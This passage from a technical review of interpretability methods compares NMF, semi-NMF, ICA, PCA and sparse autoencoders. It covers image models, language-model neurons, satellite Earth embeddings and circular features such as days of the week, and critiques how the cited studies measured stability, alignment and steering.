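| ICE, an earlier NMF method | 99.7% | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| CRAFT | 97.6% | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| FACE | 99.8% | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| LAD | 100% | 0.973 | 0.902 |

ICE preserved nearly every prediction but had by far the lowest deletion score. A full set of atoms can therefore contain the information the classifier needs even when the highest-ranked atoms are not the ones it depends on.

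Another weakness of NMF is that somebody has to name the atoms afterwards. Akash and colleagues' own method, LAD, deals with this by starting with the names. A language model first proposes names for things that might identify a class, usually 25 of them, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then estimates how well each name fits each position in the image. LAD uses these estimates as the codes H and learns only the atoms W. When Akash and colleagues let NMF learn the codes as well, accuracy held up but the deletion score fell sharply.

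LAD fixes the names of its atoms in advance, so if the classifier relies on something the language model did not propose, LAD has to spread it over atoms with other names. For a new image, LAD solves for the codes from the classifier's activations instead of taking them from CLIP, so an atom can also respond to something other than what its name describes.

### Semi-NMF and sparse autoencoders on the same images

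*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with semi-NMF and convex-NMF, whose atoms are weighted averages of data points, on several image models, whereas the tests above compare NMF methods with one another. The paper also introduces archetypal SAEs, which restrict an SAE's atoms in a similar way, and a relaxed version that lets atoms move slightly outside the data.

The table shows their results for DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Each dictionary had 2,000 atoms, and about 90% of the entries in each code were zero, so L0 was about 200. Stability is the average cosine similarity between matched atoms from runs with different random seeds. The last column comes from a separate test on collages of objects.

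| Method | Explained variance | Stability | Collage accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| TopK SAE | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Convex-NMF | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The SAEs reconstructed the activations much better than semi-NMF did, probably because of differences in training. Both methods use non-negative codes, so that constraint cannot explain the gap, and at a given sparsity the best semi-NMF solution should be about as good as any SAE. Fel and colleagues fitted semi-NMF by gradient descent with an L1 penalty, but an SAE with the same kind of penalty still reached 0.84. The result is evidence that SAEs are easier to train at this scale, not that their dictionaries can represent more.

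In the collage test, each image contained four objects from a set of 9 to 20, and each dictionary had one atom per object in the set. The score is how accurately an object's best atom, at its best threshold, detects whether the object is present. Semi-NMF beat the three standard SAEs on all four image models tested, but only by about 0.01 to 0.02. The scores are less impressive than they look because most objects are absent from any one collage. An atom that never fired would be right 56% of the time with a set of nine objects and 80% of the time with a set of 20.

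### Is factorisation more stable?

The stability scores are the strongest argument for factorisation in this comparison, because SAEs often learn different atoms from different seeds. However, *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found two problems with how Fel and colleagues measured stability.

Every run of the archetypal SAE started from the same atoms, which came from a k-means clustering of the data. When Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same start, it was more stable than the archetypal one. The average cosine distance between matched atoms from two runs was 0.07 for the TopK SAE and 0.24 for the archetypal SAE, compared with 0.43 for TopK SAEs with random starts. These figures come from DINOv2 activations for a single class of images, rabbits. On a small language model, archetypal SAEs with random starts converged more slowly than ordinary ones.

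The second problem could also affect the NMF scores, although Brzozowski and Chung did not test NMF. If the average activation is far from zero, atoms that stay close to the data all point partly towards that average, so even unrelated atoms look similar. Brzozowski and Chung found that subtracting the average activation reduced the average cosine between k-means centres for DINOv2 from 0.30 to almost exactly zero. *Archetypal SAE* describes standardising the data, which would remove this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

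Convex-NMF is especially prone to this problem because its atoms are averages of activations. Semi-NMF's atoms can point anywhere, but Fel and colleagues report that they also had a strong common direction. They measured this with the stable rank, which is the total squared length of the atoms divided by the squared length along the direction the atoms share most. The stable rank was 5.4 for semi-NMF and 142 for TopK, so about 19% of the squared length of semi-NMF's atoms lay along one direction, compared with 0.7% for TopK. A shared direction raises the cosine even between atoms that do not match. It is unclear how much of the 0.93 this explains, and measuring stability again with centred data and independent starts would settle it.

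Factorisation could also be more stable because it solves for each code. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) replaces an SAE's encoder with a search for the best non-negative code under an L1 penalty. The method, ConSDL, is therefore close to semi-NMF with sparse codes. After each search, it recalculates the strengths of the active atoms without the penalty, to undo shrinkage. It also discourages similar directions among atoms that are active together.

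ConSDL recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings on artificial activations with 768 dimensions and 3,072 to 12,288 known features. When all features were equally common, the average cosine similarity between a TopK SAE's atoms and the true ones fell from 0.98 with the smallest dictionary to 0.18 with the largest. On activations from two vision and two language models, ConSDL's atoms were 17.6% more consistent between seeds than the average for six SAE designs, and its codes were 35.9% more consistent.

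In the artificial data, more consistent methods also tended to recover the true atoms better, with a correlation of 0.90. Consistency across runs with different starting points can therefore be useful evidence that a method has found the true atoms. Choi and colleagues did not include semi-NMF among their baselines, and ConSDL's extra steps may account for part of its success.

### Semi-NMF on the neurons of a language model

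Researchers have applied similar methods to language models since at least 2021, when Zeyu Yun and colleagues decomposed the hidden states of BERT, an early transformer. Barez and colleagues describe their approach as similar to semi-NMF.

The most detailed study of semi-NMF in language models is *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025), published in 2026 as *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. It covers Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. The matrix X has one row for each neuron in an MLP layer and one column for each token. Each atom is therefore a weighted group of neurons, and its strengths show which tokens activate the group. Multiplying an atom by the layer's output weights gives the direction the group adds to the residual stream.

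The researchers fitted 100, 200, 300 or 400 atoms per layer. They kept only the largest 1% of entries in each atom for Llama and Gemma, or about 143 of Llama's 14,336 neurons, and 5% for GPT-2. The text was only 200 sentences. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten for each of 20 concepts taken from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents.

### Detecting a concept

To test whether an atom responds to a recognisable concept, GPT-4o-mini described the atom from the passages that activated it most. Five new sentences then expressed the description, and five neutral ones did not. For each sentence, Shafran and colleagues found the token whose activation had the highest cosine with the atom. The detection score is

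log (average highest cosine in the concept sentences / average highest cosine in the neutral sentences)

A positive score means the atom responds more strongly to its concept. More than 75% of the semi-NMF atoms had positive scores across layers and models. In Llama, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12, 2.35 in layer 18 and 0.48 in the last layer. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.35 means the cosine was about ten times as high in the concept sentences, and 0.48 means it was 1.6 times as high.

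Semi-NMF generally matched or outperformed public SAEs, and it outperformed SAEs with 100 latents trained on the same 200 sentences. The small SAEs were a weak baseline, though. The researchers trained 252 of them and still had trouble avoiding both dense codes and dead latents. They expect small SAEs could do better with more tuning.

The comparison with public SAEs has two other problems. The test uses a cosine for every method, which discards the SAEs' thresholds. Those thresholds made a large difference in the tests that preceded the 2023 comparison. Semi-NMF may also have benefited from familiar material, because the same language model wrote its training sentences, described its atoms and generated sentences from descriptions, while the public SAEs were trained on ordinary text.

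A ratio can also favour weak responses. An atom with cosines of 0.10 and 0.01 scores 2.3, while one with cosines of 0.60 and 0.20 scores 1.1, even though the second responds far more strongly to its concept.

### Steering

The steering test measures whether an atom can change what the model writes. Shafran and colleagues gave each model the opening "I think that" and amplified one direction while it continued the text. They used seven strengths, each chosen to shift the model's next-token predictions by a set KL divergence. They tried both the direction and its opposite, and collected eight continuations for each combination, or 112 in total. GPT-4o-mini gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how well it expressed the concept and one for fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

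The comparison included difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation for sentences without a concept from the average for sentences with it. Here it used 72 sentences of each kind. Semi-NMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means.

This is a relative success, because the scores were low. Out of a possible 2, the average combined score for semi-NMF on Llama was 0.10 in layer 0, 0.27 in layer 8, 0.31 in layer 16, 0.45 in layer 23 and 0.31 in layer 31. In the early layers, steering often made the text express the concept but damaged its fluency.

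Even these averages are probably too high, because the study kept only each direction's best result over the 14 combinations of strength and sign. If all 14 had the same true score and chance moved each measured score by about 0.1, the best would be about 0.17 too high on average. The same rule applied to every method, so it does not by itself explain semi-NMF's lead. But the study did not steer with random directions, which would have shown how high a meaningless direction can score.

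Another problem with the difference-in-means comparison is that it gave semi-NMF an advantage in later layers when a description came from a semi-NMF atom. In those layers, GPT-4o-mini described each atom from the tokens that its direction makes more or less likely. The test then measured whether steering with that direction produces text that fits the description, which is partly true by construction. Difference-in-means had to match the same description using sentences written from it. A fairer test would use concepts chosen independently of both methods.

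### Neurons shared by the days of the week

Semi-NMF on neurons also shows which neurons different atoms share. Shafran and colleagues fitted atoms to sentences about dates and times, and counted the strongest neurons that each pair of atoms shared. The atoms for the seven days shared a core group of neurons and overlapped little with unrelated atoms. Saturday and Sunday shared additional neurons with each other, as did the five working days. Each day also had some neurons of its own.

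The researchers then amplified these groups in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the logits, the scores that the model turns into next-token probabilities.

| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Changes for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
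| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Amplifying the shared core raised the logits for all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Each day's own neurons raised the logit for that day and lowered the logits for the other days, except that Thursday's neurons slightly promoted "Wednesday" and Saturday's slightly promoted "Sunday".

This is better evidence than the detection scores that the groups play a role in the model's computation, because changing the neurons changed the output in the predicted way. But the table covers only the names of days, so it does not show whether the core also promotes months or other words about time.

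Shafran and colleagues suggest that feature splitting in SAEs may reflect this structure in the network rather than an artefact of SAE training. The shared neurons support this, but they do not determine how many features there are. The network could have one general feature for days plus seven specific ones, or seven features whose directions overlap. Similarly, a core of neurons that is active at every mention of a day can have its own atom or be part of all seven day atoms, like the torso in Donoho and Stodden's swimmer example.

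### Factorising the atoms again

The researchers also applied semi-NMF to the atoms, using fewer atoms each time, which produced the reverse of feature splitting. In GPT-2 Small, atoms for individual days merged into broader ones for the middle or end of the week, and then into one for days of the week in general.

They checked the pattern on a broader set of 873 sentences, reducing 500 atoms to 200. For each broad atom, they took the ten tokens that each of its specific atoms promoted most and calculated what share were also among the broad atom's top 50. This was 46% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% when they paired broad atoms with random specific ones. The specific atoms had almost no promoted tokens in common with one another.

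Shafran and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is a property of the layer, not of the method. The comparison with random pairs does not establish this. The second factorisation rebuilds each specific atom from the broad ones, so a broad atom resembles its specific atoms by construction and will tend to promote some of the same tokens. Averaging two unrelated atoms, say for tyres and violins, would probably also give a direction that promotes words from both. Merged groups of random atoms would be a stronger control.

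It is also unclear whether these results would hold for a dictionary large enough to cover a model's general knowledge. With 400 atoms and 200 sentences, semi-NMF has two atoms for every sentence, so some atoms could store individual sentences. The detection test partly guards against this by using new sentences, and larger dictionaries did improve detection in most layers. But in layer 12 of Gemma, detection got worse as the number of atoms grew, possibly because there were more atoms than distinct concepts in the sentences. Barez and colleagues describe semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs on small-scale evaluations, but say there have been few systematic large-scale comparisons.

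## PCA, ICA, NMF and sparse autoencoders on the same embeddings

Most comparisons of these methods leave one of them out or give them different data. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) fits PCA, ICA, NMF and SAEs to the same vectors. These vectors are the final output of two networks that process satellite observations instead of text, and remote sensing researchers call them embeddings. For every 10-metre square of land, AlphaEarth condenses a year of observations into 64 numbers, and Tessera into 128.

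### Maps as an independent check

When researchers score the latents of an SAE trained on text, a language model usually writes the descriptions and judges them. Pixels have locations, so researchers can often check latents against existing maps of what is there. Benson and colleagues compared each latent with 14 published maps of land cover, roads, soils and landforms. Because the maps define their classes differently, the team sorted the classes into 20 concept groups, such as water, forest and cropland.

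Dated events allow an even stricter check. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, trained separate SAEs for different regions on the same two kinds of embedding. Around California's 2021 Dixie Fire, they found 32 latents that became more active on burned land the year after the fire. On 207 other fires in the western United States, the latents' average activity peaked in the expected year 89% of the time, against a median of 14% for random groups of 32 latents. The random groups came from the same trained dictionary, so the test does not show that an SAE with random atoms would have done worse.

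Young and Keshav also retrained this SAE with five seeds. Individual atoms changed, with a median cosine of 0.63 between best matches, but the average direction of the fire group stayed nearly the same (cosine 0.93 to 0.96). This fits the idea that SAEs can find the same subspace but divide it into different atoms.

The maps are not fully independent of the embeddings. AlphaEarth learned partly by reconstructing other data, and Google's slides *5th OPERA workshop GEE team on DSWx HLS and DSWx S1* list two United States land-cover maps among AlphaEarth's training sources. Neither is among the 14 maps, but some of the 14 were made with data from the same satellites as the embeddings and could share their errors. Tessera's training used no maps, so results that hold for both embeddings are more reliable.

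### The set-up

Benson and colleagues sampled 210,000 patches of land, each 64 by 64 pixels, and used 100,000 for training, about 10,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Neighbouring patches are about 4 km apart, but a typical AlphaEarth dimension stays correlated over more than 1,000 km. The test therefore measures how well a dictionary handles land similar to its training patches, but not how well it would handle a continent absent from training.

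They trained L1, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, mainly with 1,024 latents and an L0 of 8, 16 or 32. The frozen-decoder baseline, which Korznikov and colleagues had used on language models, had the same size and sparsity as the SAEs. To match an L0 of 16, they used 16 components each for PCA, ICA and NMF, and added another baseline that kept the 16 raw dimensions with the largest variance. Before running NMF, they subtracted each dimension's minimum to remove negative numbers.

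| Method at L0 ≈ 16 | Explained variance, AlphaEarth | Explained variance, Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| Raw dimensions | 0.325 | 0.124 |
| PCA | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| ICA | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| NMF | 0.684 | 0.503 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.775 | 0.534 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.934 | 0.828 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.973 | 0.919 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.970 | 0.914 |

The best SAE left 2.7% of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained, compared with 22% for the frozen decoder. On Tessera, the figures were about 8% and 47%. Learning the atoms improved reconstruction, but the number of atoms mattered much less. Going from 512 to 2,048 at the same L0 changed explained variance by less than 0.01.

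### Why ICA and PCA tie

When FastICA returns 16 components, it keeps only the first 16 PCA axes during whitening and then looks for a rotation within the space they span. The best reconstruction is the point in that space closest to the embedding. Rotating the axes doesn't move that point, so the best reconstruction is the same as PCA's.

For example, projecting the point (3, 1, 2) onto the plane of its first two coordinates gives (3, 1, 0). The strengths are 3 and 1 along the axes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and 2.83 and 1.41 along the axes (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). Each pair of strengths, combined with its axes, rebuilds (3, 1, 0).

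NMF could not have scored better than PCA on reconstruction either. Benson and colleagues computed its strengths by ordinary least squares, which also finds the closest point in a fixed 16-dimensional space, and PCA's space is the best of that size for the data it was fitted to. The reconstruction scores therefore don't show whether ICA or NMF finds more meaningful axes than PCA.

### Is equal L0 a fair match?

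PCA uses the same 16 components for every pixel, while an SAE picks about 16 of its 1,024 atoms for each pixel. There are about 2^116 ways to choose 16 atoms from 1,024, so the choice alone can carry up to about 116 bits of information about a pixel, in addition to the strengths of the chosen atoms.

To measure the effect of choosing directions separately for each input, Benson and colleagues computed all the PCA components and kept the 16 largest strengths for each pixel. Explained variance rose from 0.70 to 0.88 on AlphaEarth and from 0.52 to 0.72 on Tessera, which closed 67% and 50% of the gap to the BatchTopK SAE. On AlphaEarth, the raw dimensions reached 0.71 under the same rule, slightly more than the first 16 principal components. Much of the SAE's lead over ordinary PCA therefore comes from choosing directions for each input rather than from learning better ones.

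Description length, the number of bits needed to send a code, offers a more even comparison. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) follows the usual convention of treating the number of active latents as the cost of a code. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, count the choice of latents as well. Their upper bound for a code is

L0 × (B + log₂ m)

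where B is the number of bits per strength and m is the number of atoms. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, B = 7 gives 1,405 bits per token. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, count the choice more tightly with the binomial coefficient, because the order of the active atoms carries no information.

The same approach gives a rough comparison for AlphaEarth. The table counts 7 bits for a positive strength and 8 for one that can have either sign, and assumes that all choices of atoms are equally likely.

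| Code for one pixel | Bits for the choice | Bits for the strengths | Total | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 16 PCA components | 0 | 128 | 128 | 0.70 |
| Largest 16 of 64 PCA components | 49 | 128 | 177 | 0.88 |
| Largest 32 of 64 PCA components | 61 | 256 | 317 | 0.98 |
| BatchTopK, 16 of 1,024 atoms | 116 | 112 | 228 | 0.97 |

The SAE reaches about the same accuracy as the 32-component PCA code with half as many active directions but only 28% fewer bits, so its advantage is smaller in bits than in L0. Identifying the SAE's active atoms probably takes fewer than 116 bits, because some atoms are active far more often than others.

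L0 also doesn't account for the work of labeling the directions. A person inspecting one pixel considers 16 directions under either method, but someone first has to label 1,024 atoms for the SAE and only 16 components for PCA.

A lower L0 is not always better, even when comparing only SAEs. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on handwritten digits and compared the ones that had equal reconstruction error. The SAEs with the lowest L0 learned atoms that resembled whole digits, while the SAE with the shortest description length learned pen strokes that many digits share. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that SAEs mix correlated features when their L0 is too low. Comparing methods at a single L0 may therefore favour whichever method suits that value.

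### Do the latents match concepts?

Benson and colleagues measured alignment with the AUROC, the probability that a latent's strength is higher at a random pixel from a class than at a random pixel outside it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. A latent was aligned with a concept group if it reached 0.65 for any class in the group. A latent could also mark a class by being less active there.

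A raw AlphaEarth dimension was aligned with a median of 12 of the 20 groups, and a principal component with 9. Of the Matryoshka latents that separated any class better than chance, 88% were aligned with at most one group. This is weak evidence of success for the SAE, because 80% were aligned with none and only 8% with exactly one. With the frozen decoder, 89% were aligned with at most one group. On Tessera, the share was 97% for the frozen decoder and 93% for the Matryoshka SAE.

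Sparsity explains these results. If a latent fires on a share a of a class's pixels and nowhere else, its AUROC is

0.5 + a/2

so it must fire on at least 30% of the class to count as aligned. With 16 of 1,024 latents active, the average latent fires on only 1.6% of all pixels, which is 30% of a class only if the class covers about 5% of the land or less. A latent that perfectly identified one type of forest, covering a fifth of all forest, would score just 0.60 for forest. The test would treat it the same way as a latent with no meaning.

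For each concept group, the researchers also selected the most specific aligned latent and the most specific aligned raw dimension. The raw dimensions detected their own groups better, with an average AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.75 for the latents, but they were aligned with a median of 8 groups each. *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?* (2026) similarly finds that between 2 and 12 of the 64 dimensions are enough to classify a type of land cover with 98% of the baseline accuracy.

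A raw embedding dimension can detect a feature well and still be hard to interpret. Young and Keshav found that, in one part of Iowa, the pixels with the highest 2% of values on one Tessera dimension were mostly developed land, while the lowest 2% were almost all corn. One SAE latent, by contrast, was active mainly on corn. Across 100 areas of the Corn Belt, that latent had a median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.91. The best raw dimension reached 0.92 when the researchers tuned its direction and threshold for each area, and 0.90 with one fixed rule. In this case, the SAE mainly provided a simpler rule for reading the information.

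### ICA and NMF against the maps

For the alignment tests, ICA and NMF each had as many components as the embedding had dimensions. Benson and colleagues counted how many map classes at least one component or latent could detect with an AUROC of 0.65. AlphaEarth had 159 classes with enough pixels to score.

| Method | Classes detected, AlphaEarth | Classes detected, Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| Raw dimensions | 147 | 127 |
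| PCA | 143 | 123 |
| ICA | 128 | 94 |
| NMF | 114 | 122 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 87 | 45 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 116 | 80 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 126 | 98 |
| Frozen decoder | 110 | not tested |

ICA detected fewer classes than PCA on both embeddings. NMF detected fewer than ICA on AlphaEarth but many more on Tessera, so neither has a consistent advantage. These counts come from single runs, and they favour components that vary over all pixels. For example, a component that rises gradually from desert to forest can detect both without being specific to either.

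Another test in the appendix uses two scores from Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026), *What's in an Earth Embedding?* One measures whether the places where a latent is active look alike, and the other measures whether they lie close together. On AlphaEarth, ICA's average visual score was 0.262, the same as a component with equal strength everywhere would get. The frozen decoder scored 0.437 and BatchTopK 0.465. On average, trained SAEs beat the frozen decoder on both scores for both embeddings, which is some evidence that learned atoms are more coherent.

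The scores are much weaker evidence against ICA. The calculation rescales each component so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If an ICA component runs from −10 to 10, an ordinary pixel with a value of 0 gets a weight of 0.5, half that of the strongest pixel. The score is then close to an average over all places, whatever the component represents. SAE latents mostly avoid this because they give most pixels a weight of zero. Splitting each ICA component by sign and removing weak values would make the comparison fairer.

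### Regional pieces of principal components

The strongest SAE latents are closely related to the top principal components. In the Matryoshka SAE on AlphaEarth, six latents account for 40% of the total squared strength. For five of the first six principal components, the closest of the 1,024 atoms belongs to one of these six latents, with cosines between 0.51 and 0.79. The closest of 1,024 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.41.

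A principal component has a positive and a negative end, but these latents cannot be negative, so each covers one end. For example, one of the six is active in boreal regions, which are at one end of the first component. Benson and colleagues suggest that this follows from the training objective. About 91% of AlphaEarth's variance lies between patches, so an SAE can reduce its error most by representing large differences between regions.

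The typical SAE latent stays spatially correlated over 20 to 33 km, compared with 200 to 270 km for PCA, ICA and NMF components. The frozen decoder's latents have a similar range of 23 km, so the SAE's shorter range is weak evidence that it learned finer concepts. Three Matryoshka latents appear to divide woody vegetation into tropical, dry and boreal types. But when the researchers used the SAE's latents to divide forest patches, the result matched vegetation and biome maps no better than random divisions into compact regions, so the latents may track location more than forest type.

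### How far the results carry over to language models

The frozen-decoder result probably carries over, because Korznikov and colleagues found much the same on Gemma 2 2B. The size of the SAE's lead is less likely to transfer. Benson and colleagues tested three wider embeddings, including OlmoEarth, which has 768 dimensions, as many as GPT-2 Small's residual stream. At an L0 of 16, an SAE explained 0.65 of OlmoEarth's variance, PCA 0.30 and the frozen decoder 0.15. With about 185 active directions, the scores were 0.87, 0.79 and 0.60. A result at L0 = 16 in 64 dimensions does not reliably predict the result at the same L0 in 768.

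Satellite embeddings also differ from a language model's hidden layers in ways that affect these tests. AlphaEarth is trained to spread its embeddings evenly over a sphere, and Tessera is trained to reduce correlations between dimensions. Both objectives tend to spread the variance over more directions, which probably puts PCA at a disadvantage. Tokens have no geographic location, so the regional latents may have no close counterpart in text. The embeddings are also final outputs, so there are no later layers where one could test whether the network uses a latent.

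The problem with equal L0 is at least as serious for language models, whose SAEs are usually larger. For the Matryoshka SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the choice of latents can carry about 481 bits, while the 40 strengths would take only 280 bits at 7 bits each. Letting PCA choose its components for each token would be an easy baseline to add, since it requires no further training.

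## Features that do not lie on one axis

Every method compared so far gives a feature one fixed direction and one strength, but some properties don't fit that description. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle in which each day is equally close to the day before and the day after, and positions along a single line can't represent that. Each part of the axis assumption can fail separately. A feature may need more than one strength, its direction may change with context, or its contribution may not add to those of other features.

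### A position on a circle

Suppose a layer stores the time of year as an angle θ, using two of its dimensions:

x = (cos θ, sin θ)

A circular feature's contribution to the activations can still add to those of other features, but describing it takes two coordinates, because the points on a circle do not all lie on one line.

If all dates are equally common, the variance is ½ in every direction, so PCA's axes within the plane are arbitrary. ICA has the same problem. The average fourth power of a projection is 3/8, so the excess kurtosis is

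(3/8) / (1/2)² − 3 = −1.5

whichever direction we choose. Seven equally common points, evenly spaced around the circle, also give exactly −1.5 in every direction.

A real feature would be absent from most inputs. If it is present on a share p of them, the excess kurtosis becomes 1.5/p − 3, which is 147 at p = 0.01. ICA can then find the plane, because the plane stands out from the rest of the space, but the two axes it returns within the plane are still arbitrary. The strengths along these axes are also not independent, and at p = 0.01 their squares have a correlation of 0.33. An analyst who checked for this correlation could tell that the two components belong together, but ICA lists them separately.

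NMF needs non-negative numbers, so we have to shift the circle first. If we add 1 to both coordinates, the circle touches both neuron axes, and NMF with two atoms can only return the neurons themselves. If we add 2, there is a gap between the circle and the axes, and many pairs of atoms fit exactly, with angles between them ranging from 41 to 90 degrees. So the atoms NMF can return depend on the size of the shift. Semi-NMF needs no shift. Three atoms 120 degrees apart reproduce every point on the circle, but so does any rotation of those atoms.

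An SAE that uses one latent at a time has to cover the circle with separate atoms. If m atoms are evenly spaced and each point uses the nearest one at the best strength, the average squared error is

½ (1 − sin(2π/m) / (2π/m))

Each point has a squared length of 1, so this is also the share of the squared length that the SAE misses.

| Atoms on the circle | Average squared error | Cosine between neighbouring atoms |
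|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.064 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 0.023 | 0.87 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 0.97 |

Doubling the number of atoms cuts the error to roughly a quarter, but it doesn't make the circle any easier to see, because the SAE returns 24 separate latents, perhaps labelled "early March" or "mid-August", among thousands of others.

If two latents can be active at once, four atoms pointing right, up, left and down are enough for a perfect reconstruction, and a one-step encoder computes their strengths exactly. But a point on the unit circle halfway between two of these atoms has strengths of 0.71 and 0.71, which gives an L1 norm of 1.41. With an atom pointing straight at it, the L1 norm would be 1. A sparsity penalty therefore favours many atoms over a few shared ones.

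So a set of axes can encode a circle very accurately, but reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the method identifies which axes belong together. This matters for steering, for example. If we start at (1, 0) and add the upward atom at strength 1, we reach (1, 1), which is only halfway round to the top and well outside the circle. No amount of the atom will bring us all the way round to the top. To move along the circle, we have to raise one latent while lowering another, so we need to know that the two form a pair.

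### Circles in trained models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a plane reducible if some rotation splits it into two independent features, such as latitude and longitude, or if it is a mixture of cases that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. Their test for independence, which resembles ICA, tries every rotation of the plane to find the one where the two axes share the least information. If they still share a lot, the plane does not split into two independent features.

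To find candidates, the team grouped SAE atoms with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. The rebuilt activations formed circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. The three GPT-2 groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility. The team found few other groups they could interpret, and did not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

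The researchers then tested whether the models use the circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B completed prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The researchers moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer was 2.58 logits ahead of the original when the researchers located the circle from labelled prompts, and 2.01 ahead when they used the plane from the SAE atoms. Two layers earlier, the SAE plane gave a lead of 2.32, while the plane from labelled prompts had no effect. A group of SAE atoms can therefore identify a plane that the model uses, even though no single atom does.

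A model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. GPT-2 has circles for both days and months but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems and 10 of the 144 month problems.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that even a model that can do calendar arithmetic may do the calculation outside the circle that represents the answer. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, which correctly answered 82% of questions like "what month is six months after August?" when the interval was at most a year. At each layer, they searched for a small subspace whose contents they could swap between two prompts to change the answer predictably. The month and the interval combine at layer 18, on the last token of the prompt. The circle for the answer only becomes reliably detectable on that token in layers 22 to 25.

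At layer 18 the model does ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it output the sum in over 60% of cases, counting those where it added an extra 100, and never made it output a month.

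This undermines the conclusion by Engels and colleagues that the circles are the basic unit of computation in these tasks, but it does not contradict their intervention, which changed the day that the model read from the prompt. It does not support one-dimensional features either, because the sums themselves lie on circles. Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents a number by its position in cycles of 2, 5 and 10, among others, and that 28 neurons in layer 18 compute these positions for every task they tested. But they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to change the answer by moving these positions, so other information probably contributes too.

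Curved features also appear in tasks that don't involve cycles. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve. Families of sparse latents cover this curve, with each latent responding to one section, much as each place cell in an animal's brain responds to one location. The researchers confirmed the mechanism with interventions and found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions.

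### A ring or seven spokes?

Engels and colleagues found that the representations of the days of the week clustered at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between, so the ring might represent only seven separate values. But in Mistral 7B, "very early" moved a day's representation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next, which suggested that the ring might represent time continuously.

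In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activation for a weekday around the ring of weekdays in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. They ran supporting experiments in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. Little changed near each day, but the output changed quickly between days, so the response looked like a staircase. The regions of low sensitivity also extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

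Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier seen smooth changes when they moved along the same ring at layer 28. That layer is close to the output, so few layers remain to sharpen the difference between days. Gupta and colleagues also got a smoother response there.

They also reproduced the shift with time of day, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. To test whether the model uses the ring to predict the time, they used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. An equally large move along a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. Time of day therefore seems to have its own direction, as the axis assumption predicts.

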